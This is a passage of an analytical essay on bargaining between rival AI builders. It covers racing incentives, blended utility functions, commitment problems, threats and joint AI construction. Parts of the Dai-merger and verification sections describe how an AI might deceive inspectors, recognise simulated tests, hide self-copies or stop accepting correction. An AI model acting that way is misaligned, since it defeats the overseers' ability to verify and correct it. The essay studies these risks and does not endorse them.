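When the winner takes all, each builder does better by racing, whether or not the other races. Under the 75-25 deal, a builder does better by racing only if the other races, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back. Under the 60-40 deal, each does better by holding back in either case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs to compare racing with a moratorium. In its model, a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W here is the size of the winner's advantage, so the model could represent a deal as a lower W.

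### Getting stronger before the talks

Even if a deal removes the reward for finishing first, builders can still gain by becoming stronger before they sign it. In the earlier bargaining example with linear utilities, the Nash solution gave A 57 percent of the resources. If A raised its chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent before the talks, its share would rise to 64 percent, a gain of about 0.7 percentage points for each point of added probability.

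If each side's share of resources matched its odds of winning the race, raising those odds by one percentage point would add one percentage point to its share. Under the Nash solution, this gain shrinks as the race becomes more dangerous. If both sides saw a 90 percent risk of disaster, the same increase in odds would add only 0.1 percentage points.

Economists have studied the same problem in disputes over land and other resources. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that first decide how much to spend on arms, then either fight over everything that remains or divide it and trade. Even if they expect to settle, they may arm to improve their bargaining position, because arms determine what each could expect from a war.

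How much they spend depends on the rule they use to divide the resource. Splitting the surplus gives both countries the same gain over what they expect from war. Equal sacrifice starts instead from the best settlement each could hope for, and has both fall short of it by the same amount. When the gains from trade are moderate (an elasticity of substitution of 3 between the two countries' goods), the model implies the following spending by each country:

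| What the countries expect | Share of resources spent on arms |
|---|---|
| War | 50% |
| Splitting the surplus | 41% |
| Nash solution | 37% |
| Equal sacrifice | 31% |

A settlement reduces arming but doesn't always end it. If the gains from trade are large enough, the countries need no arms under the equal sacrifice solution, but they always arm to some extent under the Nash solution.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) found, in an earlier model without trade, that equal sacrifice also wastes less than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which wastes less than splitting the surplus. The rules that respond least to threats give the parties the least reason to prepare them. This ranking holds when the parties are equal or fairly similar. When they are very different, or the disputed resource matters little, no rule is best for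 both.

For AI builders, arming would mean acquiring chips, hiring researchers and training more capable systems. In the economists' models, arms only use up resources, but a more capable AI could cause the disaster that the deal is supposed to prevent. Builders therefore have a reason to choose a rule under which each builder's share depends only weakly on its strength, even if matching shares to the odds of winning looks more natural.

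The builders could also base the shares on each builder's strength at a past date, so that nobody could gain by growing stronger afterwards. This would work only if they didn't expect to renegotiate. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that countries that can't commit to future divisions may have to keep arming for the next round of talks. War can then become attractive, since winning might make further talks unnecessary.

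### Builders outside the deal

A deal between two builders may do little about the danger if a third is still racing. In the 2013 model, three teams that don't know their capabilities, with µ = 0.5 and maximum enmity, face an 83 percent risk of disaster without a deal. If all three agreed to share the prize equally, the risk would be zero. If only two of them did, the equilibrium risk would be about 74 percent, roughly the same as in a winner-takes-all race between two teams.

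The two signatories no longer mind losing to each other, but they still mind losing to the outsider. They raise their safety from 0.17 to 0.28. The outsider raises its own only to 0.23 and wins 44 percent of the time, up from 33 percent. Its expected payoff rises from about 0.06 to 0.10, while each signatory's rises only to about 0.08.

So the outsider gains more from the deal than the builders who made it. It would still do much better by joining on equal terms, because it would then get a third of everything with no risk. The signatories should want to offer it those terms. But a builder might stay out to demand more than a third, or because it doesn't believe the others would keep their promise.

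Bringing in more builders doesn't help much if the winner still gets a large bonus. With an effective enmity of one third, as in the 60-40 deal, the risk rises from 25 percent with two teams to 50 percent with three and 70 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

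In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if it is not very capable, or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. The signatories would therefore have most to fear from a hostile builder outside the deal that is close behind them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that agreements to share technology or make payments could help identify weaker states and keep them from racing. A blend could do something similar by reserving a share for builders that stopped competing, though every signatory would have to give up part of its own share.

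### Rewards that a blend doesn't share

All these calculations assume that a builder cares only about which values the final AI serves. But the people who run AI projects may also want money, fame or a place in history, and the winner still gets those rewards when the AI's values are blended.

Suppose two builders agree on an equal blend and trust each other to load it. Each also expects a private reward for finishing first, worth 0.25 on a scale where total victory for its values is worth 1. Winning is then worth 0.75 and losing 0.5, so the effective enmity is one third, as it was in the 60-40 deal. If the private reward were worth 1, winning would be worth 1.5, enmity would be two thirds, and the risk in the no-information model would be 62.5 percent. The blend may barely change the incentives of a founder who cares more about being rich next year than about what happens to distant galaxies.

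The builders could share the money through a separate contract. To increase the follower's share, Tan recommends a "windfall clause" that would redistribute profits from the first general AI. Prestige is much harder to divide because only one project can be first. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that winning a technology race can bring prestige as well as economic or military benefits. They add that the United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966 to win the space race, in which prestige was a large part of the prize.

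Builders may hurry even without a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three sources of the pressure to race: discounting (valuing earlier benefits more than later ones), harm to others that a builder doesn't fully count, and the contest between builders. A compromise utility function mainly affects the contest. It gives an impatient builder no new reason to wait for the benefits of AI, and it doesn't make a builder count the harm a disaster would do to people outside the deal.

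A builder may also race because it believes that it would be more careful than its rival. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it for a winner-takes-all race, but it can remain even when the builders split the AI's value equally. Consider a state that thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent. If a working AI is worth 100, each state loses 100 in a disaster and the leader pays 10 for deployment, the state expects 25 from leading and 5 from following, even though it would receive half of the AI's value either way. The rival may believe the opposite and so also expect more from leading.

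Fear of disaster makes this incentive stronger. If the state valued a disaster at −200, it would expect 15 from leading and −25 from following, so its incentive to go first would double. A more equal blend can't correct this, because the builders disagree about whose AI is safer. To correct it, they would have to share their safety methods and test results, or build the AI together.

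## Whether a deal would hold once one side is ahead

A deal reduces the reward for racing only if the builders expect the winner to honor it. Political scientists have long studied the similar problem of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because fighting always brings losses, under broad conditions some peaceful division exists that both sides would prefer. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from finding that division or sticking to it. Fearon considers three obstacles: secrets about strength, stakes that cannot be divided, and promises that nobody can enforce.

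### Secrets and indivisible prizes

States know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they can gain by misleading those rivals. In Fearon's model, talking doesn't solve this problem, because if words alone could persuade a rival to demand less, every state would say them, strong or weak, and the rival would learn nothing.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and a full explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

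A builder with a secret training method has the same difficulty. It can claim to be six months ahead, but a builder that is behind could make the same claim. If it proves the claim by revealing its method, its rival can copy the method. Releasing a model that no weaker builder could have made would be more convincing than the claim alone, but might make the rival hurry. Fearon notes that costly signals of this kind don't remove the risk of war and can increase it.

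Stakes that can't be divided are easier to deal with. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, and perhaps only one group can control the first superintelligence. Fearon thought such cases were rare, because states can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself, because a lottery with the same odds as the war, but without the destruction, is always better for both sides. If two equal builders would destroy 30 percent of the prize by fighting over it, each expects 35 percent of the original prize from the fight and 50 percent from a coin toss.

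The loser of a lottery may not accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which achieves little if the losing party can still go to court. Suppose A would win a war 90 percent of the time, and the two sides draw lots with those odds instead. If A goes to war whenever it loses the draw, B's chance of winning falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Indivisibility therefore becomes a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but some party will later gain by breaking it. A blended utility function makes the prize divisible, since one AI can serve both sides, but it still depends on both sides keeping their promise.

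### When an expected lead breaks the deal

Promises between rivals can fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B are equally strong and agree that whoever finishes first will give its AI a goal that allots each side half of the resources. Both value resources linearly. If either breaks the pact, they fight through sabotage, an all-out race or war, which on average destroys 30 percent of the value. Each would then expect 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, compared with 0.50 under the pact, so both prefer the pact.

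Now suppose both can see that A is about to make a breakthrough that will raise its chance of winning a fight to 95 percent. A could then expect 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 from fighting, so it would demand at least that much and leave B with at most 0.335. B can expect 0.35 from fighting today, so it breaks the pact before the breakthrough. Both would do better if A could bind itself to the equal split.

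Powell gives a general condition for this. Bargaining fails when the coming shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. If the parties care mostly about the long run, the condition is

(rise in A's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction that fighting destroys. When d is 0.3, the rise has to exceed 43 percentage points, and in the example it is 45. If fighting destroyed only 10 percent, a rise of just over 11 points would be enough.

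This calculation is generous to B, because it assumes that B gets the best terms A would accept. In Fearon's model, the rising state imposes a change and the other state must either accept it or fight. A builder that has already loaded its own values into a working AI would be in much the same position as the rising state. B could then keep only what it would expect from fighting:

| A's chance of winning after the breakthrough | A's payoff from fighting | Most that B could keep | B's payoff if A sets the terms |
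|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

B can get 0.35 by fighting now, so even a rise to 60 percent gives it a reason to fight if A will set the terms later. A could offer B everything until the breakthrough, but those few years would be worth little to B compared with the rest of the future.

War can start this way even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may not expect an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

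If A and B are equally likely to make the breakthrough, neither has a reason to fight today, because each still gets 0.50 on average. But the pact no longer insures the loser, who ends up with at most 0.335 while the winner gets at least 0.665. In the earlier race model, with two teams, µ = 0.5, and neither team knowing its own capability or the other's, an equal pact that both trusted would remove the risk of disaster. With the unequal payoffs above, the risk is about 50 percent. If the winner could set the terms, it would be about 74 percent, almost the same as with no pact.

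A gradual shift in power is less likely to start a fight, because Powell's condition applies to the shift between one round of bargaining and the next. If A's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year and the parties adjusted their shares each time, B might never have a reason to fight. But by the time A's chance reached 95 percent, B would keep at most about a third of the resources, down from half. These models predict when rivals will fight, but a pact can also weaken gradually without a fight.

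### Striking first, and giving power away

A builder may also break a pact because it fears that its rival will do so first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

Suppose fighting destroys 30 percent of what is at stake and whoever moves first wins 75 percent of the time. Each builder can expect 0.525 from striking first, and no division gives both that much. If the first mover wins only 70 percent of the time, each can expect 0.49, so an equal split just holds because it gives each 0.5. Fearon doubted that this problem alone causes many wars, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason in such extreme terms. The problem more plausibly makes other disputes harder to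 settle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's account to AI, considers the risk of pre-emptive war significant and particularly emphasizes commitment problems.

One remedy Fearon suggests is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. A leading builder could likewise give its rivals chips or a copy of its best model.

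A side that receives a concession might use it to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. Small concessions are safer. In a model Powell adapts from Fearon's work on territory, bargaining is sure to fail only if a single concession shifts the odds of winning by a large amount, at least 43 percentage points when fighting destroys 30 percent of what is at stake. Builders can keep transfers small by handing over chips in batches, but they have to hand over a copy of a model all at once.

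Leaders may also have their own reasons to prefer a fight. Powell describes a faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose the faction in office gets 90 percent of whatever its state has and the faction out of office gets 10 percent. The leaders have a 50 percent chance of keeping office if they accept the pact, and a 90 percent chance if they fight and win. An equal pact is then worth 0.25 to them and a fight is worth 0.287, even though the state as a whole gets 0.50 from the pact and only 0.35 from the fight. They would accept a pact only if it gave their state at least about 57 percent of the resources. A chief executive who expected to lose the job after signing a compromise would face a similar choice.

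States may also fight because, as Powell notes, guarding against each other indefinitely would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. In the example, splitting the resources would be worse than fighting if each side had to use more than 30 percent of its half to guard against the other. A merger is attractive partly because neither side would need to guard against the other.

### Building an AI that keeps the promise

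MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible between parties who don't trust each other. If so, powerful AI could solve the commitment problem, even though it also makes that problem worse.

AIs might also be able to prove a secret advantage without revealing it. Suppose A claims to have such an advantage and asks for a larger share. B could commit to granting it if a program they both agree on inspects the evidence and confirms the claim. The program would output only yes or no and then erase itself, so B would never see the details. But B might learn where to look from the claim alone, and both sides would have to trust the program with their most valuable secrets.

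The best-known proposal for enforcing a compromise utility function is Dai's proposed merger, which relies on a new AI being easier to check than an existing one. A running AI might show inspectors one program while a different one controls its resources. If both sides watch a new machine being built from the first component onwards, such a substitution is harder to hide. Later discussion on LessWrong turned this into a four-step procedure.

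The parties begin by designing the joint AI. This assumes that they can write down their blended utility function precisely enough to build it into the AI, and that neither can slip in a flaw the other won't notice. The more capable side has an advantage because it can find weaknesses in the design that its partner cannot.

They then build the AI at a site that both monitor. They would also have to check the chips, the training software, and the training data, because one side could have altered any of these before they reached the site.

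Next, the parties gradually transfer their assets to the new AI. Suppose each starts with 50 units and hands over 10 at a time. After two rounds, the new AI has 40 units and each party has 30. After three rounds, it has 60 and the parties have 40 between them, so they could no longer overpower it even together. They must have finished checking its goal by then. The schedule also works only if each side can count the other's assets, since a party with a hidden reserve could stop halfway and be the strongest of the three.

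Finally, the original AIs shut down. An AI can copy itself, so its partner can never be sure that it has deleted every copy. A surviving copy matters less if the transfer is complete, because it can do little without resources, but it could still do serious damage if it knew of a hidden weakness in the new AI.

Supporters reply that advanced AIs could devise a much safer procedure than people can. They might, but a party that wants to cheat could use the same intelligence to get around it. Human builders also have a problem at the last step that AIs don't, because a company or a state won't shut itself down after handing over its machines.

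### Checking what a model wants

Dai's argument is most convincing for an AI whose goal appears as a distinct piece of code. Developers of today's large models don't write the goal as code. They train a network by adjusting billions of numbers, and its tendencies emerge from that training. Inspectors who watched the entire process could confirm which data and instructions the developers used, but not which goal the model acquired.

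In 2026, nobody can read a large model's goals from its numbers reliably enough to support a treaty on which everything depends. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a LessWrong post from that year, lists interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable among the abilities AIs might develop. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network.)

Inspectors can test how a model behaves, but tests can easily miss a rare exception. If a model departs from the compromise utility function in one situation out of a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Tests can also only simulate the most important situation, in which the model's rivals can no longer stop it, and a capable model might recognise the simulation.

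Joint construction would still rule out the simplest forms of cheating, such as training on secret data or swapping the model after inspection. It would also leave both sides equally exposed to mistakes, because neither could be confident that the model's hidden goals favoured its own side. That might make both more careful, but it wouldn't guarantee that either gets its share.

Dai argued in 2019 that keeping the power to correct a faulty blend later could prevent the merger. If A's staff could alter the merged AI, they could raise A's weight after the merger, so B would not agree to it.

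The builders could require both parties' consent for any change. This would protect the agreed weights, but if a fault favoured one party, that party could refuse to fix it. Letting either party shut the AI down would solve that problem, but each could then threaten to do so unless it got a larger share. The builders might reasonably set different rules for shutdown and for changes, for example by letting either party pause the AI briefly but requiring both to consent to a change in its goal. This still assumes that the AI will continue to accept correction once it controls most of the resources.

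Dai also warned that methods for making AI safe could put an AI at a disadvantage if they prevented it from merging. Critics question whether future AIs will have goals that anyone can separate from the rest of the network. Dai replied that AIs with separable goals could then outcompete the others by merging. Critics also point out that a program that can copy itself and hide may be able to break promises more easily than a person, who has only one body and is therefore easier for the police to find.

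### Threats

Even a perfectly enforceable deal can reward bad behaviour while the parties are still negotiating it. In most bargaining solutions, a party gets less if it would lose more from the talks failing, so each side can gain by making failure worse for the other.

In the earlier linear example, A expected 0.42 from the race and B expected 0.28, and the Nash solution gave A 57 percent of the resources. Suppose A now credibly threatens that, if the talks fail, it will use some of its power to create things that B hates. If this lowers B's disagreement payoff to 0, A's share rises to 71 percent, and if it lowers the payoff to −0.30, A's share rises to 86 percent. A gains half a point for every point of harm it threatens, and loses half a point for every point by which carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff. A therefore gains from any threat that would hurt B more than A if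 carried out. B has the same incentive, so both may put effort into finding out what the other hates most.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares a lot about animal mistreatment, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. An ordinary trade would have left them both better off.

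MacAskill and Moorhouse are otherwise fairly hopeful about compromise between moral views, but conclude that threats could destroy most of its value. On some views, suffering counts for much more than happiness. If resources spent on the worst things did 100 times as much harm as the same resources spent on the best things did good, carrying out threats with 1 percent of all resources would more than cancel the value of the other 99 percent. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and may lose most of their resources to people who do.

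They recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if it takes considerable sacrifice, but are unsure whether a legal system against them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

The builders could try to remove the incentive to make threats by agreeing on a disagreement point that ignores them. They would set this point by asking what each side would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. A would still race, because it wants to win, but it would not create things merely because B hates them. The rule is harder to apply to a builder that says it would have expanded its arsenal anyway.

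### Making failed bargains less harmful

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. It changes the instructions that the parties give their representatives so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. It doesn't settle who should get what.

One way to do this is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim meant to attract threats. For example, B could make its AI dislike a harmless pattern of flashing lights as much as it dislikes animal suffering. A could then threaten to display the lights instead of threatening to hurt animals. If the talks failed and A carried out its threat, no animal would suffer.

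This is safe only if A finds the new threat as useful as the old one, so B's AI has to give in to both equally often. A must also be able to verify that B's AI really cares about the lights, because if A thinks the new dislike is fake, A will threaten the animals as before. The surrogate reduces the harm from a threat that A carries out, but B still loses resources whenever it gives in.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) extends the idea to parties that each choose a computer program to act for them, where the programs can respond to each other's code. A change to the programs is a safe improvement if it leaves neither party worse off, whichever pair of programs they started with, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. The programs achieve this through "renegotiation", in which they replace a bad outcome with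 one that is better for both.

Suppose A's program demands 70 percent of the resources and B's demands 50 percent. Without renegotiation, the programs fail to agree and the race gives A 0.42 and B 0.28. With renegotiation, they could move to an outcome worth 0.50 to A and 0.36 to B without either accepting the other's demand.

Renegotiation is a safe improvement only if both sides keep the same programs. Once A knows that failure will be less damaging, it may choose a program that demands more. Suppose A could have 0.57 for certain or demand 0.70, which it thinks B would accept half of the time. Without renegotiation, the demand is worth 0.56 on average, so A takes the certain 0.57. With renegotiation, the demand is worth 0.60, so A makes it. The parties would therefore need to consider how a fallback affects both their demands and the outcome when those demands clash.

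Program games usually assume that the parties maximise expected utility, commit at the same moment and can verify each other's code. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops several of these assumptions. In this model, two AIs prepare for the talks and then bargain. While preparing, each can commit to some rules, find out what the other has committed to, avoid finding out, or develop better ways to make commitments. Bargaining begins when each knows which program the other has committed to.

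A program can adapt to its opponent. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other program will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Two such programs can settle on an equal split. But an AI might commit early to demanding 60 percent to force its rival to adapt. The rival may respond by making sure it can't learn of that commitment. If both sides commit early and avoid learning of the other's commitment, their demands may be incompatible.

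The model doesn't assume that the AIs will predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium, so two capable AIs can still fight. A commenter on the post suggested that graduated penalties could limit the damage. In the commenter's example, two AIs each insist on 51 percent, and each destroys part of what the other takes whenever it gets less. Both finish with 47 percent, which is a loss but far better than losing everything.

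The post assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information. It also leaves out the choices made by human developers. For builders who want a blend, those choices matter most, because they determine what kind of negotiator each AI will be. A company could put rules about fair bargaining in the document that describes how its model should behave and let auditors inspect it, though the auditors would still have to find out whether the model followed those rules.

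### Terms that survive a changed world

A builder may keep its promise and still disagree with its partner about what the promise means. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, examines contracts that people sign before advanced AI arrives and must apply afterwards. The parties may not know which future will happen, may be unable to list the possible futures, and may find the actual one unlike anything they have known. In an example without AI, a business rented a neon sign long-term, and then war brought restrictions on lighting at night.

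Trying to cover every possibility in advance takes time and money, and negotiators will still overlook things. They also cannot be sure how a court will interpret their words. A treaty that gave each side "half of all resources" might not settle whether energy counts the same as matter, or who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached.

O'Keefe concludes that a stable agreement may have to leave some decisions until advanced AI exists, while setting standards for how to make them. Contract and treaty law offer five tools for this: options to accept an offer later, doctrines that release parties when circumstances change dramatically, flexible standards, renegotiation, and decisions by a third party.

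Some of these tools would be dangerous in a deal between rival builders. International law sometimes releases states from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. A decisive lead in AI is such a change, but it is also the event that the weaker builder wanted protection against, so the treaty would need to state that a lead does not release anyone. Renegotiation is dangerous for the same reason. After A's breakthrough in the earlier example, B could keep at most 0.335 instead of the 0.50 it had signed for.

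An option could work better if the weaker side held it. B, for example, might have the right to trade its weight in the blend for a fixed share of resources if the AI interpreted the blend in an unexpected way. A flexible standard could require the AI to preserve the purpose of an equal split when the wording no longer fits. The builders could also agree on a formula that shifts the weights with evidence, as in Critch's theorem, so that they have less to argue about later.

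Flexible terms help honest parties deal with surprises, but they give a powerful party more room to interpret the deal in its own favour. Rigid terms leave less room for that but may produce absurd results in circumstances nobody foresaw. Rival builders could fix the weights in the utility function and each side's minimum share, and leave the details to an arbitrator chosen in advance. The arbitrator could settle what a term such as "half" means, but would need some way to make the leading builder obey, such as control over hardware that the leader could not replace.

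## Arguments over signing before anyone knows who will win

While neither builder knows which of them will win, each can insure the other against losing by agreeing to share. Once they are sure who will win, the expected loser has little to offer in return for a share, so the expected winner has little reason to give one.

### What ignorance is worth

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of getting all the resources or none, and each values resources by their square root. The gamble is worth 0.50 to each. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer to split, even though splitting gives neither more resources on average. Each would accept any share above a quarter, because √0.25 = 0.50. After setting aside a quarter for each, they can bargain over the remaining half.

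If A's chance of winning is p, A will accept any share above p² and B any share above (1 − p)². That leaves 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the earlier US-China example from Fin Moorhouse's paper for Forethought (10,000 units for the winner, 1 for the loser, logarithmic utility).

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to bargain over | Left in the US-China example |
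|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

A stops accepting an even split once its odds of winning pass about 71 percent. At 90 percent, a deal is still possible, but A would need the larger share.

Waiting lowers expected utility even for parties who start with equal chances of winning. Suppose next year's results will make either A or B the 90 percent favourite, and today nobody can tell which. If the two sign an even split now, each gets a utility of 0.71. If they wait and then use the Nash solution, the favourite will get about 92 percent of the resources and the other 8 percent. Today, the expected utility of waiting is 0.62 for each.

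The two sides must also roughly agree on their odds of winning. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that rivals may interpret the same uncertainty in fundamentally different ways. They can still disagree somewhat, because a deal insures each side against losing. Both would accept an even split as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 71 percent, or above 92 percent in the US-China example.

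According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that collaborators should start before they know who will benefit most, but expected this to be hard because few people yet recognised the project as important. For the time being, Bostrom suggested promoting a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

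More leaders now see the stakes. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump telling reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." But leaders who now believe this may also believe they know who is ahead. The best time to sign is after governments take the prize seriously and before they can tell who will get it, and that period could be short.

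Bostrom also noticed a weakness in the insurance argument. People's returns to resources may diminish less in future, for example if resources can buy more years of life rather than more entertainment than people have time to enjoy. If returns did not diminish at all, the parties would gain nothing from insuring each other.

The same argument applies to power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be certain of running their own life than have a 10 percent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of running none.

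### Moorhouse's other deals

Sharing resources between great powers is one of three deals that Moorhouse thinks people must make early or not at all. Another concerns how much there will be to share. For example, Annie and Bob each expect to have 100 units if the economy expands into space and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie doesn't mind risk, while Bob values each tenfold increase equally. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the expansion happens, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. It also improves Bob's prospects, which he valued as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal and values as much as a guaranteed 35.5 after it.

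Two builders could adapt this by letting their shares depend on how much their AI makes available. The builder that is easier to satisfy would get the larger share if the total is small, and the other would get the larger share if the total is large.

Moorhouse's remaining deal depends on moral discoveries. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral view is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally whether or not it is correct. Each has 50 units either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the view is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and he gains slightly too. Ava can't do much better than double her impact, however important the view would be if true, because Ben has only 50 units to trade. Two equally matched superpowers would face the same limit.

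Somebody has to decide whether the moral view is correct. Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben choose an AI model, the wording of the question and when to ask it. They could also require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour first, and let it cancel the deal instead of ruling for either of them.

### When one side is already ahead

Moorhouse considers sharing between great powers the most promising early deal but also the hardest to achieve. The side that is ahead may prefer to wait until its lead is more certain. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance in the example above, and next year's news is equally likely to raise that to 90 percent or lower it to 70. If the two countries always divide the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting, it would get either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble it values as much as receiving 6,091 for certain.

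China would get 4,211 by signing today but expects only 3,759 from waiting, so it can concede some of the difference to persuade the United States to sign now. If the United States got 6,150 and China 3,850, for example, both would do better than by waiting. Moorhouse proves that the surplus is expected to shrink with time whatever the current odds, so the weaker side can always make some concession and still gain from signing early.

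The proof assumes that both sides share one estimate of the odds and that this estimate already includes everything they expect to learn. A leader with a secret breakthrough would expect its odds to rise and would hold out for more. The proof also doesn't account for the temptation to break the deal later.

### Guardrails

Moorhouse's safeguards are mainly for deals between individuals, who might sell a share of the future without understanding its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

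One safeguard is to let only parties who show that they really understand a deal sign it. That might work for private investors, but no one has the authority to bar the government of China or the United States from signing because it failed such a test. The nearest equivalent for builders might be a long public debate before ratification, which would use up some of the time when not knowing who will win helps.

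Another is to cap what anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap would still keep much of the insurance. In the first example, if the winner had to hand over only a tenth of the resources, each side would value the race at 0.63, compared with 0.50 without a deal and 0.71 with an even split. The cap would do much less for safety. In the earlier model of a race between two teams, where neither knows its own or its rival's capability and µ = 0.5, a 90-10 deal between builders with square-root utility lowers the risk of disaster only from 75 to 62.5 percent.

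The parties could also agree to void the deal if it turns out to have been badly misconceived. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would go further and let a future AI model decide whether the parties had seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could have known at the time. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from regret over a fair bet that turned out badly. The winning builder will always regret having insured the loser, so a loosely worded clause would release the winner, who is the most important party to bind.

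### A consensus superintelligence

A commenter called OscarD made a more ambitious proposal in response to Moorhouse's own summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). OscarD thought the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build one "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good".

In a cautious version, each country would have some influence in a moral parliament inside the AI. OscarD prefers a version in which the countries agree on a few core moral precepts, or only on a process of moral reflection. They would then design a moral curriculum together, with plenty of Western and Chinese texts, and let the AI act as it saw fit.

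A weighted blend preserves what both governments want now, whereas the consensus AI would have no such weights and might side with one government or decide that both were wrong. OscarD expects both to accept this because each presumably believes that sound moral reasoning would support its own system, whether liberalism or socialism with Chinese characteristics.

Suppose each government is 70 percent confident that the AI will come round to its view and devote everything to it. If both value resources linearly, each expects 0.70 from the consensus AI and 0.50 from an even split. With square-root utility, the split is worth 0.71, so both would slightly prefer it. Both would do better still by guaranteeing each side 10 percent and letting the AI allocate the rest, which is worth 0.76 to each.

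This is a bet like the one over the colour of the cake, and the two sides can't both be right. If the AI reached a conclusion that neither government shared, each might receive only the guaranteed 10 percent. The curriculum could also bias the result, so the governments would probably fight over the reading list as hard as they would have fought over weights.

OscarD's other reason for wanting a single AI is that two systems might threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in a rush to settle space. Moorhouse is more hopeful about keeping two. Another commenter, Will Aldred, called the proposal essentially a values handshake and added that a united civilisation would be in a stronger position if it ever met aliens.

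OscarD admits that the idea is far outside current politics but doubts that it is much less feasible than a resource split, which might need a jointly built AI to enforce it anyway. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for a more modest step, with both countries backing the world's best AI laboratory. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for "a consensus-based global governance framework", but Xi was talking about laws, monitoring and emergency responses, not about which values a superintelligence should have.

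### Fixing values too soon

Moorhouse's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Similarly, most societies don't let children get tattoos or take on debt, because children may not fully appreciate what they are giving up. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions.

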